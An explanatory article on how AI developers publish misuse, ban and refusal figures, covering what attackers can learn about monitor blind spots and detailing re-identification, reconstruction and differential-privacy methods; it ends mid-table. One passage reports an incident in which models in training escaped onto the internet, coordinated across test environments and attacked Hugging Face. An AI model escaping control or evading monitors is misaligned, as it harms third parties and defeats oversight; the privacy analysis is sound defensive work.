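# Publishing AI misuse and refusal statistics without exposing users or attack methods

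## What do AI developers publish about misuse, and who might exploit it?

AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish figures on how people misuse their products and how the companies respond. These include counts of banned accounts, appeals, reports of child sexual abuse material and referrals to the police. The companies publish some of these figures by choice and others because the law requires it. Figures that cover very few people can help someone identify one of them, and figures on how well a company catches misuse can help an attacker find misuse that goes undetected.

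Outsiders want the figures because they have little other information. Anyone can see some of what moderators let through on a social network, but chatbot conversations are private. Only the developer can see how often people ask for help with fraud or violence, how often it detects these requests, how many customers it bans by mistake and how often it reports a conversation to the police. Legislators who want to curb misuse and users who worry about surveillance both depend on these figures.

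### From a prompt to a statistic

If a user asks a chatbot for an email that impersonates a bank and asks for the reader's password, the model may refuse to write it. Developers train models to do this. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), an overview published under the EU's law on online services, describes training Claude on a written set of principles while human trainers review its responses. A refusal can also be partial. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT should discuss violence for historical or educational purposes but leave out operational detail. Anyone counting refusals has to decide how to classify these partial answers.

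Developers also run classifiers, separate AI systems that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set classifiers to detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model to answer. Anthropic calls this a fallback and distinguishes it from an outright refusal.

The developer's monitor may flag a conversation as possible misuse whether or not the model refuses the request. The monitor consists of the classifiers, rules and human reviewers that a developer uses to find misuse of its service. OpenAI's includes blocklists and hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The model can refuse to write the bank email without the monitor flagging the request, or it can write the email and the monitor can flag it a second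 later. If the model writes the email and the monitor doesn't flag it, the case doesn't appear in any statistic.

A monitor's detection rate is the share of actual misuse that it catches, and a blind spot is a kind of misuse that it catches rarely or late. Detection rates are hard to measure in live use because the calculation requires the number of missed cases, which is unknown. Developers mostly measure them on test material with known answers. A rare published example concerns an image classifier that OpenAI announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* in November 2026. SafetyKit, an early partner, found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

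Readers can easily mistake other accuracy figures for a detection rate. A second partner, fal, reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is the share of flags that were correct, which fal could calculate from the flags alone. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would then be about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be correct, but the comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed.

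A person may then review the flag. According to OpenAI's post, trained staff read the conversation in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, needs closer investigation or can be dismissed, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. A novelist, for example, might have a good reason to want that bank email. The post says staff assess whatever the system flags, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated six days later, says only that the company's team "may review" flagged content.

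If OpenAI finds a violation, it can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. It may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user can appeal a ban.

The case is counted only then, and the total depends a good deal on the unit. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts actions separately, so removing one item and closing the account behind it count as two, and that it files warnings under "suspension". The number of reports on child abuse material isn't a count of people either, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user, or about one image that turns up in different places.

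### Four kinds of release

Developers publish counts, rates, descriptions of individual cases, and incident timelines. They publish counts most regularly, and Anthropic's count of banned accounts is the longest series. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Its latest update reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

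| Anthropic | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The last column is calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures and is approximate, because an appeal can concern a ban from the previous half-year. Even so, the share of successful appeals has tripled. This could be because Anthropic made more mistakes or because its reviewers became more lenient. Not every ban is for misuse in the ordinary sense. In August 2025 Anthropic named only its usage policy as grounds for a ban, but by January 2026 the grounds also included its commercial terms and its list of supported countries. Anthropic does not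 explain the jump to 11.4 million where it reports the figure.

Anthropic has also changed the unit it uses for child-safety figures. In the second half of 2025, it reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that collects such reports and passes them to the police. For the next half-year, it gave the number of reports instead, which was 15,079. It classed 12,614 as hash matches, 2,018 as classifier detections and 193 as reports of grooming, trafficking and similar dangers, but listed no category for the other 254.

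OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives half-yearly figures for child-safety reports and government requests for user data, but not for bans. For government requests, OpenAI also has comparable figures from the previous half-year. The number of police referrals comes from a separate post of October 30, 2026, which Rijo (2026) examined in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

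| OpenAI | Latest figure | Period | Half-year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety reports | 126,597 | January–June 2026 | – |
| Government requests for account details only | 620 | January–June 2026 | 224 |
| Government requests for the content of conversations | 146 | January–June 2026 | 75 |
| Emergency government requests | 28 | January–June 2026 | 10 |
| Referrals by OpenAI to the police | over 200 | July–September 2026 | – |

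The last row is separate from the three above it because it covers referrals to the authorities, not requests from them. Rijo points out that, with the referral figure, OpenAI did not name any countries, give the number of arrests or a figure for an earlier quarter, or say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to particular measurements.

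At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had tuned them to be cautious, so that figure includes harmless questions as well as misuse. Later releases gave only the percentage change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's testing, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of its coding tool to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Readers cannot work out the old or new level from these percentages.

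Developers publish refusal rates on test prompts, but they don't publish regular counts of refusals, and the test rates don't measure how often real users ask for forbidden things. Anthropic and OpenAI include no refusal count in their half-yearly figures, and neither does Microsoft in its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026. Microsoft's classifiers flag prompts and can withhold the result. The company tracks the classifiers' precision and recall (detection rate), but it publishes neither the blocked prompts nor the accuracy figures. In a footnote, Microsoft gives a legal reason. It says Bing's search and AI features do not generally carry out "content moderation" as EU law defines it, because the content does not come from users and Bing does not host it. Microsoft does report 1,817 appeals over AI-made images and videos.

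The closest thing to a refusal count is OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of five leading politicians in the month before the 2024 US election. There is also at least one refusal rate from live use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a new classifier system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That rate doesn't include justified refusals.

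Part of the missing data would be easy to collect. According to Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier cuts off a response, the response is returned with the label "refusal" and a category. When a model declines in its own words, the reply is ordinary text, so a developer would need another classifier to count those refusals. The total would still be hard to interpret, since a high number could mean a lot of misuse or an oversensitive model.

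Developers also publish threat reports, which describe single cases in much more detail without presenting them as typical. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of accounts that promoted a supposed research institute based in Israel. The institute's website carried copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. Threat reports occasionally include refusals. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covers one such case, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister.

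An incident timeline sets out what happened, when the developer noticed and what it did. Unlike the other kinds of release, it shows the delay between the first sign of an incident and somebody understanding it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's corporate restructuring and therefore not a neutral source, gives a timeline for an incident that began with OpenAI's own models rather than with a user. Models in training found a way onto the internet without authorization. As early as May, a team noticed AI agents from separate test environments exchanging messages on an improvised board but did not understand the significance. OpenAI later rebuilt a service that the agents had crashed, which wiped the board. The agents then got out again and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with over 17,000 actions in a weekend.

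### The two adversaries

Some hostile readers want to identify a particular person. They might be an estranged partner, an employer, or a government that wants to know which of its citizens asked a chatbot about protest. These readers usually know something already, such as that a colleague lost an account in the spring or that the police searched a particular house, and they try to match it to the published data. Linking published data to a particular person is called re-identification. A total of 11.4 million bans doesn't help them, but many published figures are far smaller. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported exactly two government requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, although it gave only a range, "0-99", for US national-security demands in 2024. In the same half-year, OpenAI disclosed data from one account in response to emergency requests.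 Microsoft's table of government orders, which is broken down by country and type of content, lists a single order from France about prohibited products. None of these entries names anyone, but a reader who already knows part of the story might be able to link one to a person.

Accounts of single cases can bring such a reader closer to identifying a user. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic traced one surveillance system to a single subscriber, whom it believed to be a consultant in Bamako working with Mali's state intelligence service. Few people could fit that description. A developer can also expose someone by linking to details published elsewhere. Rijo found that OpenAI linked to a news report about an arrest in Brazil to show that its police referrals do good. The report gave the age, occupation and home state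 of the accused man, whose lawyer denies his guilt.

The other adversary wants to keep using a model for what its developer forbids. This could be a fraudster, a spyware maker or a state-backed team. They want to know which kinds of misuse the monitor rarely catches, what exposes an account, and how long they would have before a ban, not who the other users are. Anthropic expects such people to try to get around Fable 5's safeguards because cyberattacks can be profitable. They can also learn by opening accounts and seeing which ones get banned, so a published figure harms the developer only to the extent that it adds to what they can learn this way. For instance, SafetyKit's 90% implies that the classifier missed 10% of the cases in one test, which is of little use to an offender who doesn't know which cases it missed.

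A measure that protects against one adversary may do nothing against the other. If Anthropic reported "fewer than ten" content requests instead of two, it would hinder someone trying to identify a person but not someone studying the monitor. Even an exact detection rate, calculated over a million conversations, exposes no individual, but it might still help an attacker find the category where detection is weakest.

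## How can a table of totals reveal one person?

A reader can often work out a figure left out of a table by subtracting the other figures from the total. Suppose a developer publishes the number of accounts it flagged in March, by kind of misuse and by country. Small cells, which are entries that count only a few people, may reveal something about one of them, so the developer leaves out every figure below five. Statisticians call this suppression. In the invented table below, the developer has suppressed one entry, for hacking in Malta.

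| Accounts flagged in March | Portugal | Ireland | Malta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 268 | 141 | suppressed | 412 |
| Fraud | 530 | 322 | 37 | 889 |
| Violent threats | 96 | 58 | 12 | 166 |
| Total | 894 | 521 | 52 | 1,467 |

The two remaining hacking figures add up to 409 and the total is 412, so the missing entry is 3. The Malta column gives the same answer (52 − 37 − 12 = 3).

To stop this, the developer has to suppress a second entry in the row, such as Ireland's 141. The reader then knows only that Ireland and Malta had 144 accounts between them. But the reader can still work out Malta's figure from the Malta column, so the developer must also suppress Malta's 12 accounts for violent threats. The reader could recover that 12 from its row (166 − 96 − 58), so Ireland's 58 must be suppressed too. CHHS's *Statistical Masking*, guidance from California's health and human services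 agency, calls these extra suppressions complementary suppression.

Malta's two missing entries add up to 15, so with all four entries gone, its hacking figure could be anything from 0 to 15. If the developer has announced that it suppresses figures below five, the reader knows that one of Malta's two entries is below five and can rule out 5 to 10 for the hacking figure. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a handbook chapter for statistical agencies, recommends explaining the method to the public without giving its exact settings, because those settings could help someone undo it.

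The developer has hidden three harmless entries, covering 211 accounts, to protect one that covers 3. More information is lost in detailed tables, where more of the entries are small. In an example from the UK's Government Analysis Function, which supports analysts across the civil service, suppression removes nine of the twelve entries in a table of women claiming benefits, by age. The guidance describes the resulting table as safe but with little useful information left.

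A quarterly total can also reveal a count that was suppressed in a monthly table. If the developer reports 19 Maltese hacking accounts for the first quarter, with 9 in January and 7 in February, readers can subtract to find that March had 3, no matter how carefully the developer suppressed counts in the March table.

### Comparing two editions of a report

Suppose a user wins an appeal and the developer reissues the March table. The only changes are that the fraud count for Malta drops from 37 to 36 and the totals drop by one. Someone who knows that a colleague in Malta lost an account in March and got it back on appeal can now tell that the developer had suspected the colleague of fraud.

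Neither 37 nor 36 is a small cell, so the developer's rule would not suppress them. The Government Analysis Function lists as a disadvantage of suppression that it does not protect against differencing, which means comparing overlapping tables to find the difference between them. It also warns that frequent releases raise the risk, because little changes from one to the next.

The reader could still be wrong. The figure would also have dropped by one if two appeals had succeeded and the developer had added one late flag, and the colleague's case might have been in another category. The Government Analysis Function points out that a false claim about someone's involvement in crime may cause great distress. Here, even the correct conclusion attaches a suspicion of fraud to someone whose appeal the developer upheld.

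The developer could avoid the problem by leaving old tables unchanged and reporting successful appeals in one worldwide total, but the March table would then keep a known mistake. Anthropic's figure of 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026 is such a total, and no single appeal stands out in it.

A change of categories can have the same effect as a correction. sdcTools gives the example of two tables of working hours for the same area. The lowest band in one table is under 20 hours and contains six men, while the lowest band in the other is under 25 hours and contains seven. One man therefore works between 20 and 24 hours, although neither table shows him separately. A developer could expose a user this way by moving one type of scam from "fraud" to "impersonation" and publishing the same month under both definitions.

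### How large does a group have to be?

The usual safeguard is a minimum group size. For small areas, the Government Analysis Function treats counts of 1 and 2 as unsafe. With a minimum of three, no entry describes just one person, or a pair in which each could work out who the other is. Many organizations use ten instead, largely because it is a round number and other people use it, according to *10 is the safest number that there’s ever been*. The main reason to go above three is to make differencing harder. In the early 2000s, a team at the UK's Office for National Statistics tested this on random data. Their analysis has since been lost, but it found that opportunities for differencing fell very quickly once the minimum passed five or six.

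A minimum count for publishing a figure works only if it applies to people rather than events. The Government Analysis Function notes that four hospital admissions could be one patient admitted four times. Likewise, 12 of OpenAI's child-safety reports could pass a minimum of ten and still concern one user. Population size also matters, because three flagged accounts are much easier to trace in Malta than in the whole EU.

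Some organizations publish individual records with the names removed, for which the corresponding rule is k-anonymity. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-diversity*, call a dataset k-anonymous if identifying details, such as age and country, cannot distinguish any record from at least k − 1 others. If a developer released records of flagged accounts with k set to ten, every combination of country, month and age band in the data would match at least ten accounts.

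Machanavajjhala and colleagues show that this fails when the members of a group share the sensitive trait. If the developer flagged all ten accounts for fraud, a reader who knows that an acquaintance is among them learns the reason without finding the acquaintance's record. A larger group does not help if its members all share the trait too. Tables of totals have the same weakness when a row consists mostly of zeros. In an example from sdcTools, all six married people in an area work full time, so anyone who knows that a neighbour there is married can infer that the neighbour works full time.

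A mixed group can also expose a person if the reader already knows something about them. Suppose the developer flagged five of the ten accounts for fraud and five for violent threats. A former partner who has been receiving threatening messages will have little doubt that the user is among the five flagged for threats.

A misuse table counts only people whose accounts the developer flagged, so a reader who can tell that someone is in the table has already learned something damaging about them.

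### Rebuilding a database from many counts

Subtraction recovers one entry at a time, but in 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that someone with enough counts can recover most of a database, even if every count is slightly wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives an accessible version of the proof. The attacker knows identifying details about all n people in the database and wants to learn a secret yes-or-no fact about each, such as whether the developer flagged them for fraud. The attacker can get counts of how many people with a given set of details have a "yes". Each count may be off by up to αn, where α is the maximum error as a share of the database.

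Suppose the attacker gets a count for every subset of the n people, each off by at most αn, and picks any list of guesses whose totals are within αn of all those counts. That list is wrong about at most 4αn people. If it were wrong about more, over 2αn of the mistakes would go in the same direction, say "no" where the truth is "yes". One of the counts covers exactly those people. Its true value is over 2αn, but the list implies 0. No answer could be within αn of both, so the attacker could not have picked that list. If each count is off by at most 5% of n, the attacker therefore gets at least 80% of the secrets right.

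A group of just 30 people has over a billion subsets, so nobody will ever publish a count for each one. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version, which needs a number of randomly chosen counts roughly proportional to the number of people, n. This version requires more accurate counts, with errors well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people.

Misuse tables meet few of these conditions. OpenAI's exact counts of government requests are accurate enough, but Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million bans is not, because it is rounded to the nearest 100,000 and can be off by 50,000, while √n is only about 3,400. Both companies publish far too few counts. The counts also need to overlap, sorting the same people repeatedly by different details. Cohen and colleagues note that histograms, in which each person falls into a single bar, have the necessary mathematical property only weakly or not at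 all. A table that lists each flagged account under one kind of misuse is a histogram. Finally, the attacker would need a list of the people who might be in the table, with their details.

Exposing one person takes much less than rebuilding every record behind a table. *Generate-then-Verify* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied US census tables on households, using a synthetic file from the Census Bureau in place of the secret records. The bureau had already rebuilt many records of individuals from its 2010 tables, but household records have more columns and are harder to recover. Each block in the test had between 2 and 20 households and 621 published counts. Liu and colleagues could not fully rebuild any of them, because several sets of households always fitted the counts.

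The researchers looked instead for claims that were true of every set of records that fit the totals. Their software generated up to 100 possible versions of a block, kept the claims that held in all of them, and then searched for another version that contradicted each one. If no such version existed, the claim was certain. In about 40% of blocks, this method singled out at least one household by eight of its ten recorded characteristics.

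*DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) describes an attack that needs far fewer counts, one for every four people in groups of roughly 450 or more. The attacker knows the target's age, sex and race, knows that nobody else in the group shares all three, and wants to find out whether the target is Hispanic. The attacker also has records of similar people and uses them to train a model that predicts the answer from the published counts. When Mao and colleagues set the attack to wrongly label only one in 1,000 non-Hispanic people as Hispanic, it still identified 14% of the Hispanic people.

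A misuse table could have that many counts per person. Monthly counts of ten kinds of misuse in each of the 27 EU countries would make 1,620 entries over six months, or one for every four accounts if the table covers about 6,500. These entries would overlap much less than those in the census tables, and the attacker would have to know that the target was in the table. Breakdowns by age or sex would bring it closer to the conditions of the experiment, but the half-yearly figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't include them.

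### Detecting whether someone is in the data

An attacker may want to know only whether a particular person is in the data. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to find this out from pooled DNA. At the time, many genetic studies kept each participant's DNA data private but published how common each variant was in the whole group, at a large number of points where human DNA varies.

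The method compares three numbers at each point: the variant's frequency in the target's own DNA (Y, which is 0, ½ or 1), in the pool (M) and in a reference population with similar ancestry (Pop). It then calculates

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

D is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. One value of D is worth very little, since a single person among 1,000 barely shifts the pool's average. But if the person is in the pool, the values lean slightly positive overall, and the method tests whether they do by dividing their average by its standard error:

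T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

Here SD is the standard deviation and s is the number of points. Because of the √s, a hundred times as many points make the signal about ten times as strong. In simulations, Homer and colleagues needed 10,000 to 50,000 points to detect people who had contributed between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA. In real mixtures from more than 40 people, they identified every contributor, with no false alarms. In mixtures from two people, they could also detect someone from a parent's DNA.

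The attack needs a detailed profile of the target, a well-matched reference population and thousands of published averages. A misuse table has perhaps a few dozen figures, and they don't correspond to any detailed profile that someone could have of a user, so the attack doesn't work on tables like the Maltese one. It might work on a more detailed release. If a developer published how often each of 50,000 words appears in flagged conversations and in ordinary ones, an employer with a copy of an employee's chats could try a similar test.

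### Do two real examples identify anybody?

OpenAI reported that its emergency disclosures to the police in the second half of 2025 involved one account. A small-cell rule would have suppressed that figure, but OpenAI gives no country, month or type of emergency, so an outsider has nothing to match with a news story. The police who made the request can recognize their own case, but they learn nothing new about the user.

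If the entry had read "one account, Malta, October", a reader in Malta might have been able to guess whose it was. OpenAI makes these disclosures only when it believes they are necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury, and such emergencies often get into the local news.

Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) propose three tests of whether data is anonymous: it must not isolate anyone's record, allow a link to other data about the person, or support an inference about them. The law firm Freshfields notes that the inference test also covers totals from which someone could deduce an outlier's characteristics. OpenAI's entry arguably fails the isolation test because it picks out a single account, but it seems to pass the other two. The EDPB also allows a publisher to assess anonymity separately for each party, based on what that party can do, so the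 entry could be anonymous to the public but not to the police force that sent the request.

The other example is an illustration in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). In Anthropic Insights, a research tool, Claude answers fixed questions about a sample of conversations, and the company releases the tallies, leaving out those with too few users. Suppose that in a group of 100 conversations, 70% show "low" user frustration and 29% show "medium". The one remaining conversation must be "high". In a group of 1,000, the same rounded percentages would leave between 2 and 20 conversations.

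Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organization. That seems reasonable for frustration, since the reader knows neither who wrote the conversation nor whether anyone they know was in the sample. The position would be harder to defend if the question were whether the user had admitted to a crime and the group's description pointed to a single workplace. Anthropic accepts that an attacker can do harm without singling out one person, and that the sensitivity of the subject matters. It considers narrowing a group to twenty real people much more serious if they wanted advice on ending a relationship than if they liked swimming.

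Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies. That should make the groups harder to trace to individuals, but readers could still work out a missing category when all the others are published. As in the Maltese table, preventing this would require leaving out a second category.

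## How much random noise would protect a misuse table, and what would it cost?

A developer can prevent readers from recovering exact entries by subtraction if it adds a small random number to each entry before publishing the table and calculates the totals from the altered entries. In the March table, Malta's 3 hacking accounts might become 5. A reader who subtracts the other entries from the total gets 5 again and still doesn't know whether the true figure is 1, 3 or 8. The developer also doesn't have to leave out harmless entries such as Ireland's 141.

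The size of these random changes, called noise, depends on how much protection each person should get. Differential privacy, a mathematical definition from 2006, expresses that protection as a number.

### What differential privacy promises

Let M be the whole procedure that turns the data into a published table. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ only in one person's data. D₁ could be the March data with a particular user in it, and D₂ the same data without that user. In words, including one person's data can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, and leaving it out can do no more than that either.

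With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague is in the March table can be at most 62% sure after reading it. With ε = 6, the factor is about 400, and the same reader could be as much as 99.8% sure.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalized its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) in March 2025. In the 2023 draft, NIST treated an ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. Many organizations have used values between 1 and 20, and NIST warned in the draft that values towards the top of that range don't always give meaningful privacy.

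According to *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026), a developer can publish ε and every detail of the method except the random numbers without weakening the protection. Publishing the exact settings used for suppression, by contrast, can help someone undo it. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) compared the settings used in industry and research and found that companies still often disclose too little.

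Differential privacy doesn't prevent everything a reader might infer about a person. In the March table, 37 of Malta's 52 flagged accounts were flagged for fraud, and noise would leave that pattern visible. Anyone who knows that a colleague is among the 52 can guess fraud with about a 70% chance of being right. Differential privacy permits this because a reader could make much the same guess from a table that left out the colleague's data.

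### Calculating the noise

For a simple count, the developer can use the Laplace mechanism. This adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The spread of the distribution depends on its scale, b:

b = Δ/ε

The sensitivity, Δ, is the most that one account can change the count. Adding an account therefore shifts the curve of possible results by at most Δ, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). This factor equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

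The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/b), so the noise stays within about 3b of zero 95% of the time. The table below uses ε = 0.5.

| Figure | True value | Δ | b | 95% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned worldwide | 11.4 million | 1 | 2 | ±6 |
| Accounts flagged for fraud in Malta | 37 | 1 | 2 | ±6 |
| Accounts in a very rare category | 4 | 1 | 2 | ±6 |
| Refusals, up to 200 per account | any | 200 | 400 | ±1,200 |

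An error of 6 is negligible in a total of 11.4 million, which Anthropic's rounding can shift by far more. Noise also barely changes a detection rate calculated over a million conversations, so it doesn't hide a weak monitor. But an error of 6 makes a count of 4 useless, because the published figure could easily fall anywhere between −2 and 10.

The developer could publish negative results as zero, but that raises small counts on average. An empty entry would then average 1, so a table with 100 empty entries would show about 100 accounts that don't exist.

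The ±6 also assumes that each account appears in only one entry. If the developer can flag one account for both fraud and hacking, Δ for the table is 2 and the error in every entry doubles to ±12. A person with 30 accounts could change the table by 30, so a per-account guarantee protects that person much less than it appears to.

### Capping what one account can add

Refusals are harder to protect because one user can cause so many of them. A script might provoke 50,000 in a month, and without a cap there would be no value of Δ to put into the formula. The developer therefore counts at most 200 refusals per user, which is the cap shown in the table. Lowering it to 10 would reduce the error from ±1,200 to ±60.

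However, a cap makes the count too low when some accounts exceed it. Suppose 9,800 accounts have two refusals each and another 200 have a hundred each, for a total of 39,600. A cap of 10 reduces the total to 21,600, which is 45% too low. A cap of 100 would exclude no refusals here, and the noise would add an error of ±600, or 1.5%.

A country with one hundredth as many accounts would have 396 refusals, so an error of ±600 would be larger than the count itself. The cap of 10 works better there because it cuts the error to ±60, although it also lowers the count to 216. No single cap suits both the worldwide total and the small country. Noise averages out over many months, but a cap always lowers the count. The refusals it leaves out come from the heaviest users, who may include people trying hundreds of versions of a forbidden request. If those people doubled their attempts, the capped count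 wouldn't change.

The developer could avoid most of this by counting accounts with at least one refusal. Δ is then 1, and the small country's figure is 100 ± 6. Readers would learn how many users were refused but not how persistent they were.

Some releases protect single events instead of people. Version 1.0 of Signals, OpenAI's statistics on what people use ChatGPT for, came out in February 2026 with a guarantee of ε = 2 for each message. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) listed version 3.0 by October 2026. For someone with ten messages in the version 1.0 data, the ε values add up to 20, which is a much weaker guarantee because e^20 is nearly 500 million. This matters little for Signals, because OpenAI samples only 100,000 messages a month and few people will have more than one in the sample. It would matter in a misuse table, since a fraudster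 might send hundreds of messages about the same scam.

Signals also uses a looser form of the definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. NIST warns in its draft that a procedure can meet this version while publishing one random person's data unaltered if δ is larger than 1/n, where n is the number of people. OpenAI sets δ at one divided by the number of messages, which is exactly at that threshold if the guarantee is about messages. OpenAI's bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise doesn't fail in this way, but the stated δ alone wouldn't rule out such a failure.

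### How repeated reports add up

When a developer publishes several tables about the same people, the simplest upper bound on the total privacy loss is the sum of the tables' ε values. Twelve monthly tables at 0.5 each add up to 6, well outside the range for strong privacy in NIST's draft.

That total applies to a user who appears in every table, such as a crime novelist whose drafts set off the monitor each month. NIST's draft makes the same point about monthly caps, which protect what someone does in one month but not what they do every month. A table of bans is less of a problem because a developer usually bans an account only once. The account then appears in one monthly table, and its loss stays at 0.5.

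Reporting less often makes the figures considerably more accurate. Suppose the developer wants to limit the total to ε = 1 a year for every user. Each monthly table then gets one twelfth of that, with an error of ±36 in every entry. Each half-yearly table gets 0.5, with an error of ±6. Adding up six monthly figures to get a half-yearly one would give an error of about ±80. With half-yearly tables, though, nobody outside the company would hear about a surge in March until July at the earliest.

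Overlapping reporting periods also add to the total privacy loss. LinkedIn publishes monthly hiring reports that each cover three months, so one job change affects three reports. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a blog post by a privacy researcher, therefore triples LinkedIn's stated figure to get ε = 14.4 for each type of hiring report. A misuse table covering the latest three months would have the same problem if the developer updated it monthly.

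Publishing a corrected table would also add another 0.5 to the privacy loss, because the developer has to draw new noise for the whole table. Suppose it removes one Maltese fraud account after an appeal. If it reused the old noise, the published figure would drop by exactly one, revealing the removal. If it drew new noise for that entry alone, no other entry would change, so readers could see which one had been corrected.

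Adding up the ε values gives the worst case. Because the noise in different tables rarely skews results in the same direction, the likely privacy loss over many releases grows more slowly than the sum. For 365 daily tables at ε = 0.1, the sum is 36.5, but a standard formula from the tighter methods gives about 11 if the publisher accepts a δ of 1 in 100,000. For the twelve monthly tables, the same formula gives 9.8, which is worse than the plain sum of 6. According to NIST's draft, these methods likewise bring no significant gain when an organization publishes only a few statistics.

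Gaussian noise has a bigger advantage over Laplace noise when a release has many breakdowns. One message in Signals can affect up to 21 breakdowns by up to 1.5 each. With Laplace noise, Δ would be the sum of these effects, 31.5. Gaussian noise depends on the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 6.87.

### When the list of categories gives someone away

Adding noise to the counts doesn't hide which rows exist. Suppose the developer creates a row for each kind of misuse that occurred in Malta, and a row for nerve agents appears for the first time in March. Readers then know that the developer flagged somebody in Malta over nerve agents, whatever number the row shows. The row couldn't have appeared without that person, so the table isn't differentially private for any value of ε.

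The easiest solution is to fix the rows in advance. The developer can take the categories from its usage policy and publish a noisy count for every combination of category and country each month, including the empty ones. Ten categories in 27 countries would produce 270 entries, many of them meaningless.

A fixed list can't include categories that the developer discovers only in the data, such as a new type of scam. For these, the developer can use partition selection, a private way to choose which categories to publish. In the version in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026), the developer publishes each category with a probability that depends on its count, and never publishes an empty one. This requires the looser definition. A category with one user can appear with a probability of at most δ, because without that user it would never appear. Each additional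 user can raise that probability by only a limited amount.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 1 in 100,000, differential privacy allows a category with 10 accounts to appear at most about 0.2% of the time. The limit rises to 34% with 20 accounts and to over 99% with 30. Choosing which categories to show uses up this ε before the developer publishes any counts.

*Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) reports that standard privacy software includes tools for this. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) used one of these tools to choose keywords for describing chatbot conversations, although text raises difficulties that counts don't.

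### Four methods on the same table

The next table shows four methods applied to part of the March data. The noise column shows one possible result with ε = 0.5, in which Portugal's count of hacking accounts changed from 268 to 266.

| March entry | True count | Suppression | Rounded to nearest 10 | Ranges | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta, hacking | 3 | suppressed | 0 | 0–9 | 5 |
| Malta, violent threats | 12 | suppressed | 10 | 10–49 | 9 |
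| Malta, fraud | 37 | 37 | 40 | 10–49 | 38 |
| Ireland, hacking | 141 | suppressed | 140 | 100–499 | 142 |
| All hacking | 412 | 412 | 410 | 100–499 | 413 |

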